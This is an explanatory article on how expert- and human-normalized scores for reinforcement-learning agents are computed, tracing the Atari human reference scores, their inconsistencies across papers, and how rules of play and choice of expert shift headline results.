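# Expert-normalized scores: how they are built, what they hide, and what capability reports need instead

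## What an expert-normalized score is

An expert-normalized score is a percentage that places an AI agent's result on a scale where random play is 0% and the result of a reference "expert" is 100%. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, use these scores to report an agent's performance across dozens of different tasks at once. When the expert is a person, the percentage is usually called a human-normalized score. The expert can also be another trained program, and the calculation is the same.

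The *agent* is the program under test. It receives observations, such as the pixels of a game screen, and responds with actions, such as joystick moves. An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end, such as one game. An agent's raw score on a task is normally its average score over many episodes.

### Why raw scores do not average

Each video game has its own scoring scale. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced a neural-network design for game-playing agents, reports raw scores for 57 Atari games. The human player scored −4,336.9 in Skiing and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. In Pong, the maximum score is 21.

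A plain average of raw scores over the 57 games mostly reflects Asterix and a few other games that award many points. An agent that goes from random play to a perfect result in Pong gains 41.7 points, which raises the average by 0.7. In Asterix, one change to the training method took the dueling agent from 28,188 to 375,080, which alone raises the average by about 6,086.

The same mismatch also makes training harder. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one set of learning parameters to work on seven games, so during training they counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. They still evaluated the agent on the real scores.

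Dividing each score by the human's also gives misleading results. In Atlantis, a program that picks actions at random scores 12,850 and the human scores 29,028, so the program would get 44% with no skill. The problem is worse in Skiing, where scores are negative. An agent that scored −9,021.8 would get 208%, even though it skied worse than the human, who scored −4,336.9.

### The formula

The remedy is to subtract the random score first, from both the agent and the human:

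**Human-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)**

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) gave the formula in this form when it presented DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It set 0% at the *random baseline*, which is the average score of an agent that picks its actions at random, and 100% at the level of a professional human games tester. The *reference score* is the fixed number that stands for 100% on a given task.

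Pong makes a convenient example, since its rules are short. As Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, describe them, a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first side to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Random play averages −20.7, which means it loses nearly every point. The usual human figure is 14.6, roughly a 21–6 win. Now take an agent that finishes level on points over many games, with an average score of 0:

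(0 − (−20.7)) / (14.6 − (−20.7)) = 20.7 / 35.3 ≈ 59%

An agent that only matches the console's built-in opponent therefore already scores above 50%, where 100% is human level. The highest possible score, 21, is 118%. When Lu and colleagues retrained several published agents, DreamerV3 averaged −5.5 and DIAMOND 19.7, which are 43% and 114% on this scale.

Other games have quite different ceilings. Here are some of the DQN results from the 2015 table, put through the formula:

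| Game | Random | Human | DQN | DQN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 114% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 385.5 | 1,333% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | −6.6 | 545% |
| Q*Bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 13,117.3 | 97% |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −13,062.3 | 32% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 146.7 | 0.2% |

The formula removes the game's units, so multiplying every score by ten or adding a thousand points to each would not change the percentages. But how much each point adds to the percentage still depends on the gap between the random and human scores. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human beat random play by only 2.2 points, so each extra point adds 45 percentage points, compared with less than three in Pong. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative percentage.

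*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the customary reading, in which 100% indicates human-level performance and anything above it suggests superhuman ability. Those are strong conclusions to draw from such simple arithmetic. The paper also uses the absolute value of the denominator, which is the human score minus the random-play score. This changes the result only when random play beats the human, which is rare. It does so in one set of Video Pinball figures, where random play scores 20,452 and the human 15,641. Without the absolute value, any agent that improved on random play there would get a negative score.

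Researchers rarely measure the reference score again. Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same two Pong numbers as the 2015 table. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) takes its human and random scores from DQN Zoo, a public collection of Atari agents and results. So developers compare a new agent with a person who played years earlier, under conditions they may never have examined.

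*The Curse of Diversity* also computes a second set of percentages, replacing the human score in the formula with that of Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. Changing the expert in this way is easy, and it can change the percentage drastically. In the 2015 table, one version of the dueling agent scores 206 points in Private Eye. That is 0.3% if the human score is set to 100%, but 173% if the table's Double DQN score of 129.7 is used instead.

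Scales based on different kinds of experts can have similar names. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* uses "Expert HNS" for the score based on human games testers. In *ANO*, a paper on a new training method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "Expert Normalized Score" for a scale whose expert is the trained program TD3.

### Three kinds of test suite

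Most of these percentages come from collections of tasks, or suites, of three kinds.

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It gives the agent the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, accepts 18 joystick actions, reads the score, and detects when the game ends. Two "Atari scores" may cover different sets of games. Results for the full suite have mostly covered between 49 and 61 games, but Zhang and colleagues use 40, and the Atari100K benchmark in Lu and colleagues' work has 26.

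DMLab-30 is a set of 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. *IMPALA* (2018), a paper on training one agent across many tasks and many machines, introduced it as a test of breadth. The tasks include following written instructions and playing laser tag against scripted opponents. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes mazes that a program generates anew, foraging for food in natural-looking landscapes, and visual-search tests from cognitive neuroscience. One network plays all 30 tasks without being told which one it is playing.

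The control suites use reward instead of an arcade score. The agent moves the joints of a simulated body in a physics simulator, most often MuJoCo, and collects reward mainly for moving forward. The standard bodies are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. *D4RL* (2020), which tests methods that learn from recorded data, combines these three with harder tasks, such as hammering a nail or twirling a pen with a simulated robot hand. There is no record of human performance at controlling a one-legged body like Hopper, so the "expert" in these suites is usually a trained program, though in some tasks it is a hand-designed controller or an estimate of the highest possible score.

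Normalization is as necessary here as in Atari. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference scores in current use: −20 to 3,234 for Hopper, 2 to 4,592 for Walker2d and −280 to 12,135 for HalfCheetah. On these scales, a total reward of 1,607 is 50% of expert level in Hopper, 35% in Walker2d and 15% in HalfCheetah.

### Other ways to normalize, and two early warnings

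Human play was not the obvious yardstick at first. In 2013, "The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" proposed normalizing an agent's score on each game by subtracting a chosen low value and dividing by the difference between that value and a chosen high one. It described three ways to choose the two values.

*Normalizing to a reference* uses a single benchmark agent. If that agent plays randomly, the low value is zero and the high value is the absolute value of its average score, so the result is the agent's score as a multiple of the random score. This multiple can be very large in games where random play scores almost nothing. On the 2015 figures, DQN gets 227 times the random score in Breakout and about twice the random score in Asteroids. In Freeway, random play scores 0.0, so the division is impossible. Adding a constant to every score would also change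 the result.

*Normalizing to a baseline set* takes the low and high values from the worst and best of several simple policies, such as random play or holding one joystick action throughout. This gives a more reliable range, and a result above it is a sign that the agent has learned something. The score does not measure how far the agent is from playing well, since even the best simple policy may be very poor.

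*Normalizing between algorithms* uses only the agents under comparison. The worst gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between. This keeps any one game from outweighing the others, but the scale no longer shows how close an agent is to good play. In Gravitar, the best of the five agents in the 2015 table scores 588, which would earn it a 1 on this scale but only 13% when normalized against the human's 3,351.

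*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a new agent with an old one by dividing the difference between their scores by the distance from random play to the human or the old agent, whichever scored higher. In Boxing, the dueling agent beats Double DQN by 99.4 to 91.6. Human-normalized scores put that gap at 65 percentage points because the human scored only 12.1. The paper's measure puts it at 8.5%, which better reflects how close the two agents' scores are.

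A human reference score shows how an algorithm compares with good play, which a comparison between algorithms does not. But the suite's designers had two reservations about human scores. People often do not play for score, and may instead want to see the next level, stay alive, or just try things. They also bring prior knowledge that a general-purpose learning program does not have. Kumaran and Hassabis make the second point themselves, noting that someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall.

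The two problems bias the normalized score in opposite directions. When a human player ignores the game's score, the reference is low and the agent looks better than it should. Players who already know what keys, ladders and skulls are for raise the reference, so part of the agent's shortfall reflects knowledge it has never had the chance to learn. No single correction fixes both problems, and their balance varies from game to game.

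### What fixes a headline number

A claim that an agent "reached 120% of human level" depends on who is chosen as the expert, what rules the agent and the expert play under, and how the results on separate tasks are combined into one number.

The Pong example shows how much the choice of expert matters. Mnih and colleagues' 2013 paper used a different "expert human", who scored −3, and a random baseline of −20.4. With those figures, the agent that finishes level on points scores 117%, compared with 59% with the usual ones.

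The rules can matter about as much. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested its strongest agent on 57 games with two kinds of starts. The agent's median score was 172% when each game began with up to 30 idle moves and 115% when it began from a position in a human expert's game.

*IMPALA* reports a single agent, trained on all 57 Atari games at once, with a median human-normalized score of 59.7% and a mean of 176.9%. The same 57 results therefore place the agent well below human level by the median and far above it by the mean. For DMLab-30, the paper caps every score at 100% before averaging, which *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* defends as a way to stop an agent from earning a high average through superhuman reaction times on a few tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* had also suggested plotting the whole distribution of scores, but people quote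 the single number.

AI developers now compare language models with human experts to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Each comparison involves the same three choices. A badly chosen expert, unfair rules or a convenient average can make a dangerous model look safe, or a harmless one look dangerous.

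## How the Atari human score was obtained

Most human-normalized Atari scores trace back to one professional games tester. In a 2015 *Nature* article, DeepMind compared its DQN program with this tester on 49 games. The few sentences about the tester's play in the Methods section are the main record of how the reference scores were obtained.

### The tester's session

The tester practised each game for around two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score was the average over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, and it ran at 60 frames per second, like the original console. DeepMind did not allow the tester to pause, save or reload a game. It also switched off the sound to match the agents' input, which had no audio.

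That comes to less than four hours per game, or at most about 180 hours for all 49. DQN trained on each game separately for 50 million frames. It saw only every fourth frame of the game and repeated its last action in between, so its training covered 200 million game frames. At 60 frames per second, that is about 38 days of play, the figure the article gives. On each game, DQN had more than 450 times as much practice as the tester.

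After training, DQN played 30 test episodes per game, also capped at five minutes. Each episode began with a *no-op start*, a run of up to 30 actions that do nothing, so that the episodes did not all start from the same position.

For the random baseline, DeepMind used a player that chose a new action ten times a second and held it in between, because a person can press the fire button only about that fast. A faster random player might have earned misleadingly high scores in a handful of games. DeepMind also tried one that changed its action on every frame, but this moved DQN's normalized score by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN easily beat the human player in all six. The ten-per-second limit did not apply to DQN, which chose an action every fourth frame and so could change it 15 times a second.

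### Human level at 75%

The article's abstract describes DQN's play as comparable to the tester's across the 49 games. DeepMind used a loose definition of human level for this claim, a normalized score of at least 75%. DQN reached that level in 29 games, but in six of them (Enduro, Fishing Derby, Up and Down, Ice Hockey, Q*Bert and H.E.R.O.) it still scored below the tester. It matched or beat the tester in 23 games, less than half of the total.

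Some leeway below 100% is reasonable because the tester's score is an average over a small number of episodes, so an equally good player would often score slightly lower. But that player would score slightly higher just as often, and this variation doesn't justify choosing 75% in particular.

Later work seems to have used the same bar without stating it. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports human-level performance for its dueling agent on 42 of 57 games but does not define human level. Its own percentages give 42 games if the bar is 75% and 37 if it is 100%. Readers who take "human level" to mean 100%, as is customary, will therefore overcount by five games.

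### What the article leaves out

The *Nature* article gives a standard deviation with each of DQN's average scores, but only the average for the human tester. Atari scores can vary a lot between episodes. When Lu and colleagues ran the agent DreamerV3 for 20 episodes of Alien, it averaged 885 points with a standard deviation of 447, about half the average. If the tester's scores varied that much, the standard error of a 20-episode average would be about 11%, and the reference score could easily be off by a fifth in either direction. That error is nearly as large as the gap between 75% and 100%. The tester may have been much more consistent than DreamerV3, but we can't tell from the published figures.

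The article also doesn't report the tester's earlier experience, and two hours of practice would prepare someone new to the Atari 2600 less well than someone who grew up with it. Nor does it report what DeepMind asked the tester to aim for, whether the tester had read the game manuals, or whether the scores were still rising over the 20 episodes. If they were, the average understates what the tester could do by the end.

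The article describes a single tester, so the scores do not measure how much professionals differ. This hardly matters when comparing two learning algorithms, since both comparisons use the same human scores, but it matters much more for a claim that a program plays better than people do.

### A second human score: human starts

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which spread DQN's training over many machines, introduced a different test out of concern about memorization. An Atari game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. An agent could in principle do well by learning one long sequence of button presses, and a few idle actions at the start may do little to prevent that.

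The new test, called *human starts*, takes 100 starting positions for each game from a human expert's play. The agent plays on from each position until the game ends or 30 minutes have passed, including the expert's time before the handover. Only points scored after the handover count. The agent therefore often starts in a position that its own play might never have reached. DQN's normalized score in Alien is 42.7% with no-op starts and 7.1% with human starts.

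Human starts need their own reference scores, because a player who takes over partway through a game has less of it left to score in. In Private Eye, for example, the human score is 69,571.3 with no-op starts and 64,169.1 with human starts. The random baseline also changes, from −20.7 to −18.0 in Pong. Two normalized scores for the same game can therefore come from different tests and use different human and random reference scores. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN in one agent, reported the two kinds of result in separate tables. It left the agent A3C out of the no-op table because A3C's developers had not reported scores for that test.

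### From 49 games to 57

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced Double DQN, extended the comparison to 57 games by adding Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. The paper tested these eight with human starts only. For no-op starts, it used the original 49 games and the human and random scores from the *Nature* article.

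*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* then published no-op results for all 57 games. Its table includes human scores for the eight games added to the original 49, with no indication of who played them or for how long. It also changes the human scores for 33 of the original games. The paper's account of its experiments neither mentions the change nor gives a source for the new numbers. Researchers now use the human scores in this table as the standard.

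Here are ten games with the tester's published score, the score in the dueling paper's no-op table, and the human score for human starts:

| Game | *Nature* article | Dueling paper, no-op | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.3 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Alien | 6,875 | 7,127.7 | 6,371.3 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 47,388.7 | 36,517.3 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 42,054.7 | 40,425.8 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 860.5 | 740.2 |
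| Assault | 1,496 | 742.0 | 628.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 6,951.6 | 15,375.0 |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 5.1 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 69,571.3 | 64,169.1 |

In Asteroids, Seaquest and Enduro, the newer score is two to four times the old one and much closer to the human-starts score. Human-starts episodes can last 30 minutes, so the newer scores may plausibly come from longer games. Longer games would not explain the scores in Ms. Pac-Man or Fishing Derby, where the old and human-starts scores nearly agree and the newer one is far below both. A different player, a different session or a copying error could produce that pattern.

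Against the newer human scores, the DQN scores in the *Nature* article reach 75% in 26 games instead of 29. Beam Rider, Enduro, H.E.R.O. and Up and Down fall below 75%, while Chopper Command now reaches it. In Pong, an agent that ties gets 69% against the tester's published score and 59% against the newer one.

### How the table spread

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) correctly cites the dueling paper's table as the source of its human and random scores. Other papers use the same numbers but cite a different source.

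Lu and colleagues attribute their reference scores to the *Nature* article and add that DQN Zoo distributes the same values. However, the 26 human scores they list match the dueling paper's, and 18 of them differ from the *Nature* article's. Their retrained DreamerV3 scored 2,953.5 in Ms. Pac-Man, which is 40% of human level on the listed scores but 17% on the *Nature* scores. In Boxing, where the human barely beats random play in either set, DreamerV3's 82.7 points are 688% of human level on the listed scores and 1,967% on the *Nature* scores. The discrepancy doesn't affect their main finding, which compares agents with each other.

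*GDI* (2021), a paper on a general framework for reinforcement learning, credits the human baseline to the 2013 paper that introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, but that paper appeared two years before the tester's scores. *GDI* does warn that the baseline is far below the best human players and that claims of superhuman play based on it are misleading.

Later papers also describe the player differently. *Atari-5* (2022), which selects five games to represent the whole suite, labels its column of human scores "Av. Human", and *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), a paper on training agents with less data, uses "Average Human". The *Nature* article used "average" to describe the score, which was a mean over about 20 episodes, but the newer headings seem to apply it to the person. An agent at 150% would then appear to beat a typical member of the public, when the comparison was supposed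 to be with a professional who had practised for two hours. In any case, one player's results could not show what the average person scores.

Some agents play games that are not among the 57, and for those the reference has to come from elsewhere. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the *Nature* article for most of their human scores. For three extra games they took figures from a 2020 paper by Vieillard and co-authors on a method called Munchausen reinforcement learning:

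| Game | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator Action | 0 | 3,000 |
| Carnival | 380 | 4,000 |
| Air Raid | 400 | 3,000 |

Three of the human scores are exact multiples of a thousand. Averages over 20 episodes rarely come out that round, so these look more like estimates than measurements, yet they count as much in the final average as the scores for any other game. An agent that scores 3,000 in Air Raid is at 100% of human level, but if a practised player would score 6,000, the same agent is at 46%. Zhang and colleagues do at least list the values and where they found them. They also disclose that they used AI-assisted search to find the origin of their normalization constants, which suggests that it has become hard to trace by hand.

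### How quickly other people reach the tester's level

A separate experiment gives some idea of how demanding the tester's scores are. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers chose two games in which people outscored a fully trained Double DQN (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the program scored higher (Amidar and Star Gunner). Frostbite had 71 players, and the other games had 18 or 19 each.

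None of the players had played their assigned game before. The researchers told them to use the arrow keys and the space bar, work out the rest for themselves, and play for at least 15 minutes. They paid each player $2, plus a score-based bonus of up to $2. The players' incentives and experience with the game are therefore documented, unlike the tester's.

In three of the four games, the players reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes. In Amidar, they were still below it but improving. In all four, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that Double DQN had reached after 115 hours of play. Tsividis and colleagues concede that the comparison with Double DQN is unfair, since people start with a working visual system and the program has to learn to process images from scratch.

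The experiment shows that untrained players can produce a tester-level game within 15 minutes, an eighth of the tester's practice time, but not that they can do so consistently. The learning curves show each player's best score so far, while the tester's line is an average that includes the bad games. If two people are equally good, the best of one person's games will usually beat the average of the other's, so this comparison can make the tester's scores look easier to match than they are.

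The same researchers also tested what kinds of knowledge help a beginner, using Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. With no preparation, players averaged 356 points in their first episode. Players who had read the original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched a video of someone else playing averaged 1,144. We don't know whether DeepMind's tester had read the manuals. That could have mattered, but probably not much in Frostbite, because the advantage was worth about five minutes of ordinary play and the tester had two hours.

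Another group played a version in which the birds, fish and crabs were blurred so that players could not tell what they were. Those players averaged 417 points, not significantly different from the ordinary group's 356. This is some evidence against the common view that people do well at Atari because they recognize the objects on the screen. The evidence is limited because it covers only first episodes of one game, and each group's average is uncertain by about 200 points either way. Knowing about real birds is also little help in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. The result might be different in a game with keys and locked doors.

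Tsividis and colleagues identify their "expert" as DeepMind's tester, but they describe the tester's episodes differently from the *Nature* article. According to their footnote, the average covers the 20 episodes after practice "that lasted over 5 minutes", whereas in the article five minutes is the maximum. The footnote's rule would raise the average, both by excluding games the tester lost quickly and by letting good games run past five minutes. The footnote is probably a slip, because the article is the first-hand account. The article does not include the tester's individual episodes, so it can't be used to check.

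## How the choice of human and the rules of play move the score

The DeepMind tester was a professional, but other players have scored far higher on Atari games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) introduced SABER, a benchmark that sets 100% at the human world record for each game instead of the tester's score. SABER also fixes the rules under which agents train and play.

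The case for comparing Atari programs with human records draws on practice in other games. AlphaGo's developers tested it against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the developers of StarCraft and Dota 2 programs also sought out top professionals. In Atari, researchers had called programs superhuman after comparing them with the tester.

### World records at 100%

Toromanoff and colleagues took their records from Twin Galaxies, a website that verifies video-game scores, and found one for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the usual human-normalized scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, then among the strongest agents, has a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

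About 85% of the 99,300% mean comes from one game, Video Pinball. The raw scores in the paper's appendix give the same mean over the 54 games that have both a usual human score and a record. The usual human score in Video Pinball is only 1,947 points above random play, while the record is 89 million, so the record holder's normalized score is about 4.6 million percent. Without that game, the mean drops to about 14,700%. The median hardly changes, so it is better evidence that the usual human scores are far below the best human play.

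When the record in each game counts as 100%, Rainbow's published scores fall to a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beats the record in 2 games. In half of the games, it covered at most about 4% of the distance from random play to the record.

### Sticky actions and other rules

SABER takes most of its rules from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), which found that researchers were comparing scores obtained under different conditions. The paper's main proposal was *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action, so the same button presses no longer always lead to the same result.

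To show why this matters, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that stores the sequences of moves it has tried and mostly replays the best one. They compared it with DQN, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
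| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Normalized by the usual human scores, the Brute's score falls from 81% to 1% in Asterix and from 84% to 0% in Space Invaders when sticky actions are added. DQN's scores barely change. Without sticky actions, the Brute would have met DeepMind's 75% threshold for human-level play in both games by replaying a memorized list of moves. No-op starts and human starts don't solve the problem, because the game is still deterministic once play begins. In Freeway, idle moves at the start have no effect.

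Three more rules concern what the agent gets for free:

- **Lives.** DQN's developers ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, though they tested it on whole games. This can teach an agent to avoid dying. SABER allows only the game-over signal, as Machado and colleagues recommend.
- **Actions.** Many developers gave the agent only the joystick actions that do something in the current game. SABER always offers all 18, so the agent has to find out which ones matter.
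- **Reporting.** Developers often saved the best version of an agent seen during training and reported its score. Machado and colleagues instead average the last 100 training episodes, which penalizes agents whose play collapses. DQN had its highest score at the end of training, rather than at an earlier checkpoint, in only 35 of 60 games.

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these rules, keeping the original limit of 30 minutes per episode. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the record, its mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and it beat the record in one game instead of two. The median's drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same rules, so a change of rules can cancel most of what looks like several years of progress.

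The experiment doesn't show which rule was responsible. Toromanoff and colleagues changed all of them at once and also used their own version of Rainbow, which they had checked against the original on only some games. Sticky actions had little effect on DQN, so they may not explain much of the drop.

### Episode length

Machado and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of game time, while most other researchers allowed 30. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in line with the time allowed, so the longer limit can multiply the score by six. Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no limit. They tested Rainbow and their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, with all three settings and compared the results with the world records:

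| Agent | Episode limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow with a 30-minute limit has the same median as Rainbow-IQN with a five-minute limit. With no limit, its median is slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN's at 30 minutes. A reader comparing the two agents across papers with different limits could easily pick the wrong one as better. Even under the same rules, their medians differ by only about 0.3 points. Toromanoff and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per game on most of the benchmark. In the 14 games where they ran five, the median varied between runs with a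 standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

Removing the limit raises Rainbow's mean by 65% but its median by only 20%, because a few games account for most of the gain. Rainbow-IQN was still playing Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours. Its scores in those games had no natural end point, so Toromanoff and colleagues capped each one at 200% of the record. Those three scores contribute about 10 of the 30.89 points in Rainbow-IQN's mean, so the mean depends on the choice of cap.

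A time limit, though, makes strong agents impossible to tell apart. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, Rainbow and two other leading agents had almost identical scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues think one published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, is almost certainly wrong because no agent could reach it in 30 minutes.

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, prefers the 30-minute limit, arguing that with unlimited play an agent can go round in circles forever in a game like Kangaroo. SABER ends an episode after five minutes without reward, but that won't stop an agent that earns points as it circles. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues watched their agent collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out.

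Unlimited play makes sense when the reference is a record that took hours to set, but much less sense when it is the tester's published scores, which came from episodes of at most five minutes. Even the common 30-minute limit lets the agent play up to six times as long as the tester could.

### Emulator faults

Unlimited episodes also exposed software bugs. In Battle Zone, and less often in Yars' Revenge, the game could freeze in a state where 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the episode. These freezes were the reason for SABER's five-minute rule.

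The score counter causes a different error. When an agent reaches one million points in Asterix, the counter rolls over and the emulator sends a reward of −1,000,000. An agent that plays almost perfectly can then finish with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent can outscore it. Toromanoff and colleagues saw the same pattern in Rainbow's published Asterix results and also found the fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, since no real reward in the 61 games is that low.

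The score counter probably limits the human records too. Seven of the records in SABER are 999,999 or exactly one million. Those records may only be where the counter stopped, and the players who set them could have been much better than their scores suggest.

### Counting broken records

Fan extended the record baseline to all 57 games of the standard suite and added a simpler measure, the number of games in which an agent reaches or passes the world record. Every agent Fan reviewed had left at least 35 of the 57 records unbroken, including Agent57, which had beaten the usual human score in every game.

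The agent in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) has a mean human-normalized score of 9,620% and a median of 1,146%. By the usual measure it plays at many times human level, but it passed the world record in only 22 games, and a person has scored higher in the other 35.

Fan also wants the comparison to account for the amount of practice. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, equal to 52.7 years of continuous play, which is longer than the Atari 2600 had existed. Fan proposes a limit of 200 million frames, the same number DQN had, and Fan and Xiao's agent kept to it. The limit is reasonable for claims about how efficiently a program learns, but the length of training doesn't matter if the question is only how well the finished program plays.

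### A record is not an average

Using human records as the baseline biases the comparison too, and lowers the agent's score. A record is the best result from many attempts by many people, some of whom played for hours, while the agent's figure is an average that includes its bad games. Under the same formula, a record holder's ordinary games would also score below 100%, possibly far below.

To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose a player scores at a steady rate and has the same small chance of losing at every moment. The player's best score in 1,000 games would then be about 7.5 times their average, so a player as good as the record holder would score 13% on average. Real games differ from this model, and in some, good players often reach the maximum score. If the factor of 7.5 did apply, Rainbow's median of 4.2% would become about 31%, still well short of the best players.

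For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateurs, all familiar with the games, playing 20 Atari games in 15-minute trials. In the typical game, the best trial scored about 25% above the average. They also let one person play each game for up to two hours, and in the typical game that score was more than eight times the 15-minute average. Much of the gap between an ordinary score and a record may therefore come from the length of play, although the best of 1,000 attempts would also be higher than the best of a few dozen.

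The amateurs had an unusual advantage. The game paused on every frame until they pressed a key, and if they held a key down it ran at 20 frames per second, a third of normal speed. Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of reaction time, which is about 250 to 300 milliseconds for a person. (Sticky actions do little to even this out, since they delay an agent's new action by about six milliseconds on average.)

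Under these rules, the amateurs' average beat the tester's published score in all 18 games that have one. They averaged 440 in Breakout, where the tester had 31.8, and 27,923 in Alien, where the tester had 6,875. Extra game time doesn't explain the gap, because the amateurs made about 19 moves a second, so their 15 minutes at the keyboard covered roughly five minutes of the game at normal speed, and the tester's limit was also five minutes. In Enduro, where the score depends heavily on how long one plays, they averaged 336 and the tester scored 310.

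The pauses may not explain all of it, because the people were also different. Zhang and colleagues also list the best human scores from an earlier dataset by Hester and co-authors, recorded at full speed. These included 39,710 in River Raid and 99,320 in H.E.R.O., both higher than the paused players' best 15-minute trials. The lengths of play may differ, but people can clearly score far above the tester without pausing.

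In their longer sessions, the amateurs matched or beat the world record in 8 of the 20 games. At least, they did on the records that Zhang and colleagues used. SABER's records come from the same website and the same year, but they are higher in 15 of the 18 games for which both papers give one:

| Game | Record in *Atari-HEAD* | Record in SABER | Best two-hour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 103,583 | 251,916 | 107,140 |
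| Phoenix | 373,690 | 4,014,440 | 485,660 |
| Seaquest | 294,940 | 999,999 | 585,570 |
| Frostbite | 418,340 | 454,830 | 453,880 |
| Breakout | 864 | 864 | 864 |

Against SABER's list, the amateurs match only two records, in Asterix and Breakout, where they reached the maximum possible score. Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty levels. Zhang and colleagues tried to pick records for the same version of each game, but the two lists may still mix different versions. The Freeway record is 34 in one list and 38 in the other, so an agent that scores 34 has either equalled the best human or reached 89% of that level. A record baseline, like any other, should therefore be reported with the game version, the date and the length of play.

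### New measurements of ordinary players

Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual human scores a "beginner" baseline, but recent data on actual beginners suggests that this label understates the tester's skill. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml and co-authors recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, mainly to see how people cope with altered games. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original version for another 15 minutes, with a bonus for high scores.

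On the usual scale, the new players have a median of about 14% across the 15 games. They averaged −15.2 in Pong, or 16%, and 2,626 in Seaquest, or 6%. Bowling was their best game at 63%, and in Boxing they did slightly worse than random play. (The paper lists Alien's human score next to Amidar and Amidar's next to Asterix, so these percentages use the correct scores for those two games.)

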